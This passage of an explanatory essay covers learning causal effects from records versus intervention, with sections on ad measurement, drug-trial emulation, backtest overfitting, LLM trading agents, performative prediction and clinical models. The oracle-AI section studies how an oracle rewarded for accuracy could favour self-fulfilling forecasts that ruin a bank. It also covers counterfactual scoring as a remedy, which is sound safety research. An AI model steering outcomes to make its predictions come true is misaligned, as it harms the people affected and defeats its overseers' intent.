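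They also mention an encouraging exception. Tunuguntla (2021) built his own system for bidding on advertising space, which let him keep the details of every bid, and his estimate from those records closely matched the result of a randomized experiment. One success doesn't prove much, but the adjustment formula would lead one to expect it, since a few facts about how a choice was made can be more useful than thousands of facts about the person.

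### Medicines

The results for medicines are better. *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (Wang and Schneeweiss, 2023) describes RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that tried to reproduce the results of 32 drug trials using American insurance claims. For each trial, the researchers found patients who met its entry rules and were just starting one of the drugs it compared. They matched the groups on more than 100 characteristics and published each plan before analysing the outcomes.

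In LEADER, a trial of a diabetes drug, patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes and similar events at 0.87 times the rate of the comparison group. The estimate from raw insurance claims data was 0.57, which greatly overstated the benefit, and matching brought it to 0.82. Across the project, the correlation between the trials' results and the database results was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Two-thirds of the database estimates fell within the corresponding trial's margin of error, but some were badly wrong. In IMPACT, a trial of an inhaler for chronic lung disease, the treatment reduced flare-ups to 0.85 times the comparison rate, while the estimate from claims data was 1.13, an increase.

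The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could copy closely and 0.53 for the other 16. They made this division after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the overall figure. They had also picked trials that seemed possible to copy from claims. But they completed two of the comparisons before the trials' results were public, and both agreed with the trials.

Confounding doesn't explain every mismatch between trials and database studies. According to *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a later analysis traced much of the disagreement to three features of the trials. Some started treatment in hospital, where claims data don't record it. Some made patients stop their existing medicines on entry, which doctors rarely do in ordinary practice. Others tested drugs that take a long time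 to work. In these cases, the trial and the database study were partly measuring different effects.

Wang, Tang and colleagues also collected 106 comparisons of this kind from 49 studies, nearly all of them about drugs. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 closest copies. On average, the effects estimated from records were neither much too large nor much too small, but errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so the estimate for a single drug could still be wrong. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, which drew on 29 earlier reviews, likewise found no significant difference on average but classed 43% of the individual differences as extreme.

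Observed data may show the effects of medicines better than those of advertisements, partly because the researchers usually compared two drugs for the same illness. Doctors had already decided to treat both groups of patients, so the groups were probably alike in many ways that nobody recorded. Facebook users who see an advertisement may have much less in common with those who don't.

### Smoking

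The size of an association can also help show whether it is causal. No experiment has randomly assigned people to thirty years of smoking, and in the 1950s the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered him in 1959 with a calculation. Smokers got lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. If a gene explained the whole difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to.

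Nobody knew of any such gene, and the argument helped persuade doctors without a trial. But if people who saw an advertisement buy 5% more than people who didn't, some other slight difference between the two groups could account for the whole gap.

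## Market prediction on past data and with real trades

Anyone can record share prices, and a small trader hardly affects them. Both conditions favor learning from observation alone. However, any useful pattern in prices is small compared with the noise, so it is easy to mistake luck for skill. Other traders are also looking for the same patterns, and their trades can remove a pattern soon after somebody finds it.

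### A predictor that sends no orders

A program that predicts share prices can be tested on past data without a connection to a broker. Its maker might give it five years of daily closing prices and a rule to hold a share tomorrow if today's price is above its average for the past 200 days, and otherwise to hold cash. A backtest then applies the rule to the old prices to calculate what it would have earned. If the share closes at 102 on Monday and its 200-day average is 98, the simulated account owns it on Tuesday. If it closes at 103.02 on Tuesday, the account gains 1%, less an assumed charge for any trade. The program repeats this for every day on record.

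If the result looks good, the maker can move on to paper trading, in which the program receives live prices, applies the rule and records the orders it would have sent. The prices arrive after the maker has written the rule, so the maker can't have fitted the rule to them. ECMWF tested AIFS in much the same way, with a long trial before the model entered regular service.

Traders often judge a rule by its Sharpe ratio, or return per unit of risk. This is the average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of the yearly returns (a measure of how widely they vary). A rule that beats the safe investment by 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a ratio of 0.5. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) gives a similar ratio for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Warren Buffett's firm, Berkshire Hathaway, had a ratio of 0.79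 over forty years.

### The best of a thousand useless rules

The maker will probably try more than one rule. Twenty averaging lengths, ten levels at which to sell after a loss and five holding periods make 1,000 combinations. Bailey, Ger and colleagues point out in *Statistical Overfitting and Backtest Performance* that a computer can easily try millions or even billions and pick the best. That rule will look good on past data even if none of the rules can predict the market.

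To see how good, take one rule whose true Sharpe ratio is zero, and let σ be the standard deviation of its yearly return. Over T years, luck leaves its average return with a standard deviation of σ/√T. The Sharpe ratio divides that average by σ, so the ratio's own standard deviation is

(σ/√T) / σ = 1/√T,

which is 0.447 for five years. About two times in three, a useless rule will show a ratio between −0.45 and 0.45.

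Now suppose there are 1,000 such rules, with independent results that follow a bell curve. If Φ(z) is the chance that one rule's luck stays below z standard deviations, the chance that all 1,000 stay below z is Φ(z)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 26% for z = 3 and 79% for z = 3.5, so the luckiest rule lands between those two values about half the time. On average it lands at 3.24, and its Sharpe ratio is therefore about

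3.24 × 0.447 = 1.45.

That is nearly twice Berkshire Hathaway's ratio. The best of ten useless rules would average 0.69, and the best of a million 2.17. Variants of one rule make many of the same trades, so the best of 1,000 useless variants would average less than the best of 1,000 independent rules. Even so, an investor can't judge the best rule without knowing how many its maker tried, and *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) notes that analysts and academics rarely report the number.

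Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *All that Glitters Is Not Gold*, compared backtests with later performance for 888 trading algorithms that users had written and backtested on Quantopian, an online platform. Each algorithm had at least six months of results on prices from after its user had finished it. The backtest's Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the later ratios. The gap between backtest and later performance was also wider for algorithms whose users had run more backtests, as one would expect if they had been selecting for luck. Six months is a short time, though, and noise in the later results would also have hidden some real skill.

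New data can correct this kind of error without any trades, because the luck that made a rule look best in the backtest does not carry over. A useless rule with a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1.45 should average zero in paper trading. But this can take years to show, because luck gives the ratio a standard deviation of 1 over a single year. A rule with a true ratio of 0.5 would need sixteen years before its expected result was two standard deviations above zero. Sending real orders would not shorten the wait, because owning shares does not make their prices less noisy.

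### When other traders learn the rule

Some patterns are real and fade anyway. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics of companies that published studies had found to predict share returns, such as a company's size or its share's recent gains. For most of them, they simulated buying the fifth of shares that the characteristic favoured and betting against the fifth at the other end. They then compared three periods:

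| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| The years the original study used | 0.582% |
| After those years, before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

Comparing each predictor with its own earlier record, they put the first decline at 26% and the total decline after publication at 58%.

Returns did not drop to zero when the studies' data ended, as they should have if the original findings had all been luck. They also fell further after publication, which should have made no difference if the returns were a reward for bearing some risk, because investors would still want paying for it. McLean and Pontiff attribute at most a 26% fall in returns to luck, since some of that fall may have come from a few traders who learned of a predictor before it appeared in print. They attribute at least the other 32 percentage points of the decline to people who read the research and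 traded on it.

The details fit that explanation. After publication, people traded these shares more and bet more heavily against the ones with low predicted returns. Returns fell less for shares that were expensive or risky to trade, which would have deterred some of those readers. The decline remained after McLean and Pontiff allowed for a general downward trend over time.

A backtest that ends before publication can't include this response, but a paper trader would have seen it in the new prices. Somebody had to trade to produce those prices, though it didn't have to be the program or its owner. Paper trading still doesn't show what would happen if the owner began sending real orders.

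### What an order does to the price

A large buyer uses up the shares on offer at the current price and has to pay more for the rest. To limit the damage, traders split a large order into many small ones and spread them over minutes or hours. The price still moves, on average by

I = Yσ√(Q/V),

where Q is the size of the whole order, V is the number of shares that change hands in a day, σ now stands for the share's typical daily price movement, and Y is a constant. Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested this rule on every frequently traded share on the Tokyo Stock Exchange over eight years. They estimated the power of Q at 0.489, or 0.500 after correcting a small bias in their method, and the average Y at 0.842. Other markets may differ a little. *Anomalous price impact and the critical nature of liquidity in financial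 markets* (2011) cites an estimate of 0.7 for the power in London.

Suppose a program predicts that a share will rise by 0.3%. About $100 million of the share changes hands each day, and its price typically moves by 2%. If the owner buys $1 million worth, the order pushes the price up by

0.842 × 2% × √0.01 = 0.17%.

The early purchases are cheaper than the later ones. If the price climbs along the same square-root curve as the order is filled, the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final rise, or 0.11%. The owner pays about $1,100 extra to earn the predicted $3,000. An order for $10 million would push the price up by 0.53% and cost about $35,500 extra, against a predicted gain of $30,000. A backtest that ignored price impact would show the larger order as more profitable, although it loses $5,500 even before the cost of selling the shares.

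An owner can learn about that mistake without making it. Sato and Kanazawa used the exchange's records, which identify the account behind every trade, and sent no orders themselves. Such records may be confounded, because people buy when they expect a price to rise, so it might have risen without them. Maitrier, Loeper and colleagues (2025), in *The "double" square-root law*, addressed this by shuffling the traders' identities to create artificial large orders out of unrelated people's trades. Prices followed the same rule for these as for the real ones. Maitrier and colleagues conclude that the buying itself moves the price, whatever the buyer knows.

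This is good evidence but it isn't a randomized experiment, because real people still had reasons for making each small trade in an artificial order. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) reports that the same approach works on public records that don't identify traders, so even an outsider can estimate the average cost of an order. The cost of a particular order may be quite different, especially if it is larger than any on record.

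Trading on a prediction can make it harder to test. In an example of Levmore's, Buffett buys a share at $30, his purchase raises the price to $33, and others then copy him and raise it further. The price rose as he predicted, but partly because he bought the share. Levmore argues that anyone who wants to know whether such a person can predict should have the predictions made "in a black box, with no announcements". Paper trading does this, so it is the better way to test whether the forecast was right, though a real order shows more reliably whether anyone could have profited from it.

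### Language models that remember the answers

Language models can also trade if a program gives them prices and news and submits their orders. Backtests of these models have the same weakness as forecasting questions about the past, because the answers may already be in the training data. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites a finding that OpenAI's GPT-4o could reproduce the S&P 500's closing level to within 1% for dates its training data covered, but made far larger errors for later dates.

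Jackson Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, how individual shares had moved in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. The rank correlation between its guesses and the real movements was 0.69. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which is consistent with chance.

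This kind of memory can make a trading system look profitable. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested five systems built on GPT-4o, and all did much worse after the model's training data ended. TradingAgents, which held up better than some others, lost 56% of its Sharpe ratio.

News data can also leak future information into a backtest. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so they pair a 16:05 headline with the 16:00 closing price. Wang used 2026 data to test a simple rule that bought after good company news and bet on a fall after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule appeared to earn 0.32% per trade. When it could act only after a headline's publication, at the next morning's opening price, it lost 0.07%.

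With such leaks closed, Wang ran six models through three periods of the American stock market, for a total of 91 runs. None had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what the market and common styles of investing would have earned. The models bought shares with good news, but in further tests two of them did just as well without the headlines, or with headlines about other companies. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting number ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a single run is weak evidence of a model's skill. Wang reached these conclusions entirely by replaying past markets, without placing any real orders.

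### Trials on live markets

Live prices rule out leaks of this kind. Several groups have run trials on them since 2025:

| Trial | Traders | Length | Money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena, first contest | 6 models | 17 days | $10,000 each | 2 made a profit |
| Alpha Arena, later contests | 8 models, 4 contests | 2 weeks each | $10,000 each per contest | 6 of 32 results were profits |
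| DX Terminal Pro | 3,505 users' accounts | 21 days | Users' own cryptocurrency | 16% made a profit |
| DXAP | About 100 active at a time | 69 days to mid-August 2026 | Mostly simulated, $10,000 each | A loss overall |

In the first Alpha Arena contest, which began on 18 October 2025, AI models traded cryptocurrencies. Jiemian's *Alibaba's Qwen wins global AI investing contest as U.S. rivals post losses* reports that Alibaba's Qwen gained 22.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5 lost more than 62%. In the later contests, the models traded American technology shares and together lost about a third of their money, according to Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*. Models given the same instructions traded very differently. In one contest, Grok made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418.

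These trials are too short to rank the models. Over 17 days, luck gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 4.6, which is larger than any plausible difference in skill. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) followed 21 models for 50 trading days, which only reduces the standard deviation to about 2.2. Widespread losses are more informative, and the median model made money in only two of 11 such contests, according to a count cited by Business Standard.

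The stakes are also too small to show how a market responds to a trader. Under the square-root rule, a $10,000 order for the share in the earlier example would cost about a dollar extra. A trial with that much real money tests fees and whether orders go through, but it is otherwise close to paper trading and doesn't show whether the strategy would still work with $10 million.

DX Terminal Pro is an exception, because thousands of copies of one Qwen model traded just 12 small cryptocurrencies. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one day 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts bought the same cryptocurrency within an hour. Testing a single copy with simulated trades would have missed that crowding. Every trade also carried a 2.3% fee, which partly explains the poor results.

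DXAP, a later system from the same company, shows how paper trading can make a strategy look better than it is. Its simulated orders always went through at the current price, and its accounts paid none of the regular charges that real holders of the contracts it traded pay. Many of its bets used borrowed money. A real exchange recovers that money by closing a position once its losses grow too large, but the simulation closed positions roughly twice as late. Even with these advantages, the accounts lost about $217,000 in seven weeks, and fees explained only about a third of the loss. There is little reason to try a strategy with real money if it loses under such favorable conditions, though a profit would not have settled whether it would work in a real market.

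### Uses that need no trade

A model that can't predict whether a price will rise may still predict how widely it will swing. Wiecki and colleagues found that an algorithm's volatility (the size of its ups and downs) in a backtest helped predict its later performance, unlike its Sharpe ratio. In DXAP, how much a price had moved over the previous 24 hours was a useful warning of risk. Exchange rules forced the closure of 0.7% of positions opened in the calmest conditions and 4.3% of those opened in the most volatile.

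The DXAP traders ignored this and typically took positions worth five times the money they put up, in calm and wild conditions alike, though prices in the wildest group moved 5.7 times as much. A simple risk limit, computed from past prices alone, would have reduced the multiple from 5 to about 0.9 for that group, keeping the expected swing the same. Such limits are also easy to impose. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain markets, the account's largest fall from a peak shrank by 9.4 percentage points. That took no skill at prediction, since an account with fewer shares loses less when prices fall.

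Insurance is a similar case. Suppose a manufacturer must buy copper in three months, and a price rise of more than 20% would cost it $200,000. It can insure against that for $10,000, so it should do so if the chance of such a rise is above 5%. If copper's typical three-month movement is 10%, a bell curve puts the chance at 2.3%, and if the movement is 15%, the chance is 9.1%. A forecast of volatility can therefore settle the decision even if the manufacturer has no idea which way the price will go. (Large price changes are more common than a bell curve implies, so a careful buyer would use the record of past changes instead.)

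The manufacturer faces an umbrella problem, because its insurance has almost no effect on the price of copper. A risk limit also has little effect on prices while only a few funds use it. If many funds use the same limit, a rise in volatility makes them all sell at once, which makes prices swing even more.

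## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A ship's captain who warns of icebergs has no effect on the ice, but a famous investor who warns that a share will fall may make it fall, because people who hear the warning sell. Levmore uses this contrast to explain why it is hard to tell good prophets from bad ones. The investor's forecast is self-fulfilling. Other forecasts are self-negating. In the Bible, Jonah prophesied that Nineveh would fall, but its people repented when they heard him, and the city survived.

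In another of Levmore's examples, a teacher tells a student that she is likely to fail a test, so she studies harder and passes. The warning was right when the teacher gave it, but now it looks wrong, and other students may ignore the next one. The teacher could instead have said that the student would fail unless she studied for 50 hours. But if the student studies and passes, nobody finds out whether she would have failed otherwise, so a two-part prediction like this is hard to disprove.

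A prediction is performative if publishing or using it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a trader who acts on a price forecast moves the price, an effect called price impact. A model can learn everything in its records and still predict such outcomes badly, because the records may date from when nobody was using the model.

### The Lucas critique

Economists faced this problem when they used models fitted to past data to advise governments. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that the relations in such models depend partly on what people expect, and that these expectations depend on government policy. A relation estimated under one policy can therefore shift when the policy changes.

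Suppose unemployment is 5% when inflation matches expectations, and half a point lower for each point of unexpected inflation. It falls because firms mistake a general rise in prices for higher demand for their own goods and hire more workers. For decades inflation averages 2%, people expect 2%, and years with 4% inflation have 4% unemployment. A model fitted to the records from these decades forecasts well and implies that 6% inflation would reduce unemployment to 3%. If the government then keeps inflation at 6%, unemployment may fall to 3% at first. But people come to expect 6%, and unemployment returns to 5%.

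Lucas's argument is a serious objection to learning from observation alone, but it is also an objection to relying on a short trial. One year of 6% inflation would have confirmed the model's forecast, because people would still have expected 2%. Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that stay the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what firms can produce. Records from countries with different policies could also have revealed the model's mistake, if the countries were otherwise similar.

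### Retraining on a moving target

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem a general mathematical form. A modeller normally fits the parameters θ to one fixed distribution of data. In this framework the distribution depends on the model in use, and D(θ) is the distribution that results from using the model with parameters θ. For example, if a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes the borrower more likely to default. Applicants may also change their behaviour to get a better score. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* gives an example from war, where rebels may move to avoid detection if governments act on forecasts of violence.

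D(θ) describes the result of an intervention, the decision to use model θ, and modellers usually don't know it in advance. Let ℓ(Z; θ) be the model's loss on a case Z. Perdomo and colleagues define three terms:

- The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own use produces: PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where Z comes from D(θ).
- A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk.
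- A model is performatively stable if no other model would fit better on the data that its use produces. Retraining it on those data gives the same model again.

Suppose a town publishes a forecast each year that θ thousand people will come to its festival. People like a crowd, so attendance averages 10 + 0.5θ thousand. If the town starts with a forecast of zero, 10,000 people come. It refits the model and forecasts 10,000 the next year, and 15,000 come. The year after that it forecasts 15,000, and 17,500 come. The forecasts approach 20,000, which is the stable point because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

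If each forecast visitor attracted 1.5 more instead of 0.5, the forecasts would be 0, 10, 25 and 47.5 thousand, and would keep growing until the town ran out of room. There is still a stable point, but it is at −20 thousand, and each round of retraining moves the forecast further from it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can move for each unit of change in θ. It is 0.5 in the first version of the festival and 1.5 in the second. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or θ changes. The strong convexity γ is the loss's minimum curvature, and a more sharply curved loss rises faster as θ moves away from the best value for the current data. For the squared loss (y − θ)², the slope is 2(θ − y), which changes by 2 for each unit of change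 in y or θ. Both β and γ are therefore 2, and retraining converges if ε is below 1. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.5 in the first version of the festival.

Retraining can fail as soon as ε reaches the limit. If people dislike crowds, and a forecast of θ thousand leads to an attendance of 10 − θ thousand, then a town that first forecasts 0 will alternate between forecasts of 10,000 and 0 forever, even though a forecast of 5,000 would be correct every year.

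A stable model need not be optimal. Suppose a pupil does better when her teacher is confident in her, so that her chance of passing is p = 0.7 + 0.2(q − 0.5), where q is the chance the teacher announces. Announcing 75% is accurate and gives an expected Brier score of 0.1875. If the teacher announces 83%, the pupil's chance rises only to about 77%, but the expected score improves to 0.183. Exaggerating improves the score because it makes the result more certain, which shrinks the p(1 − p) term in the expected score. An ordinary forecaster can't change that term. Perdomo and colleagues make the same point with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. They also show that stable and optimal models lie close together if the feedback is weak and the loss is well behaved.

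Even the optimal model might be worse than using no model. In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out that the framework doesn't consider the case in which nobody uses a model, so it can't define the effect of starting to use one. A bank could have a stable model that correctly predicts many defaults, including some that the bank's own interest rates caused.

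### Forecasts that come true and explain nothing

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people could react to them and prove them wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that an accurate public forecast can exist even when people react. Suppose some voters like to support the underdog, so a candidate's share of the vote is 60% minus a fifth of the share that a pollster announces. If the pollster announces 60%, the candidate gets 48%, but if the pollster announces 50%, the candidate gets 50%. As long as the vote changes smoothly with the announcement, some announcement will always come true.

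Their proofs did not show how to find such forecasts efficiently. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gives a method that works even when people's response to a forecast changes abruptly, as when school counsellors give extra help to every pupil below a fixed score. The forecaster issues a forecast, observes the outcome, and adjusts the next forecast to cancel the errors so far. After many rounds, the forecaster picks one of the earlier forecasting rules at random for each new case. The remaining error after n rounds is proportional to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

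This result supports the view that a model has to act, at least in the loose sense, because the method requires people to see each forecast and respond to it. But Perdomo also shows that a forecast can be accurate in this way and almost useless. Suppose an event's true chance is one percentage point above the announced chance when the announced chance is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and a number slightly above 50% will be right on average. But the average squared error is 0.25, the same as if the forecaster always answered 50%, so the forecasts explain none of the variation in outcomes.

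Announcing 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time and reduce the squared error to 0.01. Announcing 100% would make it happen 99% of the time, with the same error. If the event is a bankruptcy, the two forecasts score equally well, though the first is better for the company's workers.

### Clinical models that confirm their own predictions

Doctors face a similar problem when they use a model's predictions to choose treatments. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical medical centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the centre decides to reserve it for patients who will probably live longest. Researchers fit a model to past records to predict six-month survival from how fast a patient's tumour is growing.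 Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them.

But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, and in the example slow-growing tumours don't respond at all. The centre is now treating patients who don't benefit and withholding treatment from those who would.

van Amsterdam and colleagues give no figures, but suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and that radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% among those with fast-growing tumours. The model's accuracy can be measured by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better predicted outcome than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

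| | Survivors with slow-growing tumours | Survivors with fast-growing tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Only slow-growing tumours treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

The new policy causes 20 additional deaths within six months, and the model's AUC rises. The patients predicted to do badly now do even worse, so they are easier to tell apart from those predicted to do well. As in the asthma case, the prediction was correct under the old treatment, and the harm comes from using it to decide who gets treated.

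A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that warns doctors when a patient with sepsis is likely to develop dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. The doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, and the blood pressure stays up. Suppose that without early treatment 40 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would develop low blood pressure, which gives an AUC of 0.70. If treatment reduces the 40 to 10, the AUC falls to 0.50. The model now looks no better than chance, although its warnings have prevented 30 cases. A hospital that judged it by its AUC might switch it off.

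Another check is calibration, which compares predicted chances with how often the outcome occurs. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived, so this check would at least show that something had changed. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect. Useful and harmful models should therefore both lose some calibration.

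The centre might notice the extra deaths, but a new drug or a change in which patients arrive could hide them, or could produce a similar rise without the model. Like Project Stormfury, which seeded hurricanes, the centre has acted and still lacks a good comparison.

The example is invented, and the proof that a model can do harm while its AUC rises covers only a simple case, where there is one yes-or-no fact about each patient and the earlier policy was to treat everyone or no one. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found the same harmful pattern without assuming extreme treatment effects. They used no patient data, so their work shows that this harm can happen but not how many hospitals it has affected.

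Retraining can make the harm permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. Its model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the prediction falls to 0%. The model is now what Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, and its predictions for these patients are perfectly accurate. If better machines later raised their chance of survival to 30%, the hospital couldn't learn this from its records, because none of these patients would have received ECMO.

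*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and looking for patients whose doctors treated them despite a prediction of a poor outcome. This could work if there are enough such patients. But doctors may ignore a prediction because the patient looks stronger than the records suggest, which would bring back confounding.

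A prediction can also prevent learning without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases in which doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, so the prediction changes only how the patient dies. Nobody can tell from the records alone whether treatment would have saved the patient.

### Oracles and unread answers

If several forecasts could each come true once made, someone or something has to choose between them. AI safety researchers have studied this problem in oracles, AI systems whose only action is to answer questions. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise; if it forecasts a fall, they sell and prices fall. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the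 oracle should give.

Rewarding accuracy can favour the worse outcome. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month if the oracle announces 2%, but a 99% chance if it announces 99%, because depositors rush to withdraw their money. The expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196 for the first announcement and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the second. Training on this score would therefore favour the announcement that almost certainly ruins the bank, even though nobody intended this.

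An oracle that trains only on questions with settled answers gets no such reward. But Rubi and Johannes point out that its training data contain no cases in which an answer changed the outcome. The data therefore don't determine what the oracle will do once people act on its answers. It might predict what will happen after they read its answer, or what would have happened if they hadn't read it.

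*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed an oracle that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. To train one, its operators could hide a small, randomly chosen share of the answers until the outcomes are known, and score only those. Depositors can't react to a hidden answer about the bank, so if the bank fails 2% of the time when the answer is hidden, an answer of 2% gets the best expected score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling prophecies because the oracle's reward no longer depends on what happens when people read its answer.

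Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that can transmit only a limited amount of information. This limit would make elaborate manipulation harder, but a single word could still start a run on the bank.

People still read most of the oracle's answers, but each answer predicts what would happen if nobody read it. People who want a warning need this. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that someone who asks an oracle about future risks wants predictions that turn out to be self-negating. If the oracle predicts that a dam will burst, engineers can repair it. This kind of answer would be less useful to the festival organizers. The oracle would predict 10,000 visitors, the number who would come if nobody read the forecast, but 15,000 would come once the town published it.

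Hiding answers at random also tests the effect of publishing them. If banks fail more often when people can read the answers than when the answers are hidden, the difference is an estimate of the harm from publication. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij found that the original framework lacked this comparison between using a model and using none.

The remedy has drawbacks. If the operators hide 1% of answers, an oracle that answers 1,000 questions a year is scored on only about ten of them, and its users go without those ten answers, which they may have needed. Rubi and Johannes warn that this training could be slow and expensive, and that it wastes whatever the oracle could have learned from the answers people read. Users who need a hidden answer may also ask again in different words. If they read the second answer and act on it, the first is no longer really hidden, and its score can again reward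 a self-fulfilling prophecy.

The remedy can also fail when there is more than one oracle. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and Google DeepMind each ask their own oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as if its own answer will stay hidden, but it expects people to read the other's. If both forecast a rise, buyers will respond to whichever forecast they can see, which can make both come true. The two companies could agree to hide their answers to the same questions, but the agreement would also have to include every other forecaster buyers trust.

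## Learning to act from records of what others did

A model whose output changes the world needs evidence about the effects of such changes, but it may not have to collect that evidence itself. A chess player can learn from other people's games, and a surgeon from other surgeons' case notes. Unlike a log of barometer readings, these records show what people did and what happened as a result.

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) write in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that "passive data is not necessarily strictly observational". Someone who reads a scientific paper, for example, is learning from experiments, even though other people ran them. Offline learning is learning to act from a fixed set of records, with no new trials during training. Its simplest form is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what an expert did next in each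 recorded situation and then has the network do what it predicts.

### Learning how to experiment

A clone seems likely to fail on a system that the expert never met, because the recorded actions suited other systems. Lampinen and colleagues argue that it can copy the expert's method instead. Suppose an expert works on many unfamiliar machines, each with n dials that affect one another in some hidden way. On each machine the expert first sets every dial in turn and notes what happens to the others:

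do(X₁ = x₁), do(X₂ = x₂), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ).

The expert then uses the results to choose the best action for some goal. The expert always runs the experiments in the same order, so they are easy to copy. After running them on a new machine, a clone has all the information that the expert would have had. It must still use the results to make a good choice, but the records contain many examples of experts doing that, and the experts based their choices only on information in the records. So the clone can in principle succeed, provided that it can act on the new machine.

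Lampinen and colleagues tested the argument on a simulated system of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every episode. The agent had five steps to experiment and then had to make one variable as large as possible. The agent trained only by imitating a program that did this optimally. In the training records, D never affected E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make them vary together. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E.

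The agent still earned close to the highest possible reward. To check whether it was using a shortcut, the researchers compared its choices with those of simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had given the highest value or following correlations. Its choices matched the optimal ones much more closely than any of these. Further tests showed that it had to experiment on the new system, not just watch it. In a version with ten variables, the agent learned to experiment only on the five it was told were relevant, even for sets of five that never appeared in its training.

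A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earned a reward for picking up the object that was unique in one of these features, without knowing in advance which feature counted. It could first use a magic wand to change objects and see which kind of uniqueness was rewarded. The agents learned this much better if they also had to predict written explanations, such as a statement that shape was the correct feature. Explanations helped even when the rewarded object in training was always unique in all three features. Those records fit three rules equally well, and agents followed whichever rule the explanations described.

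The researchers then gave a written version to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict the next word. Its prompt contained four worked examples in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could find and use the third in a new episode, but only if the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

These results are strong evidence against the claim that a model must act to learn about acting. But they come from small, tidy systems with an unlimited supply of expert records, and Lampinen and colleagues don't suggest that learning from records is as good as learning by doing. The agent learned from the records how to find things out, but it still had to act to discover what was true of each new system.

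### Mistakes that compound

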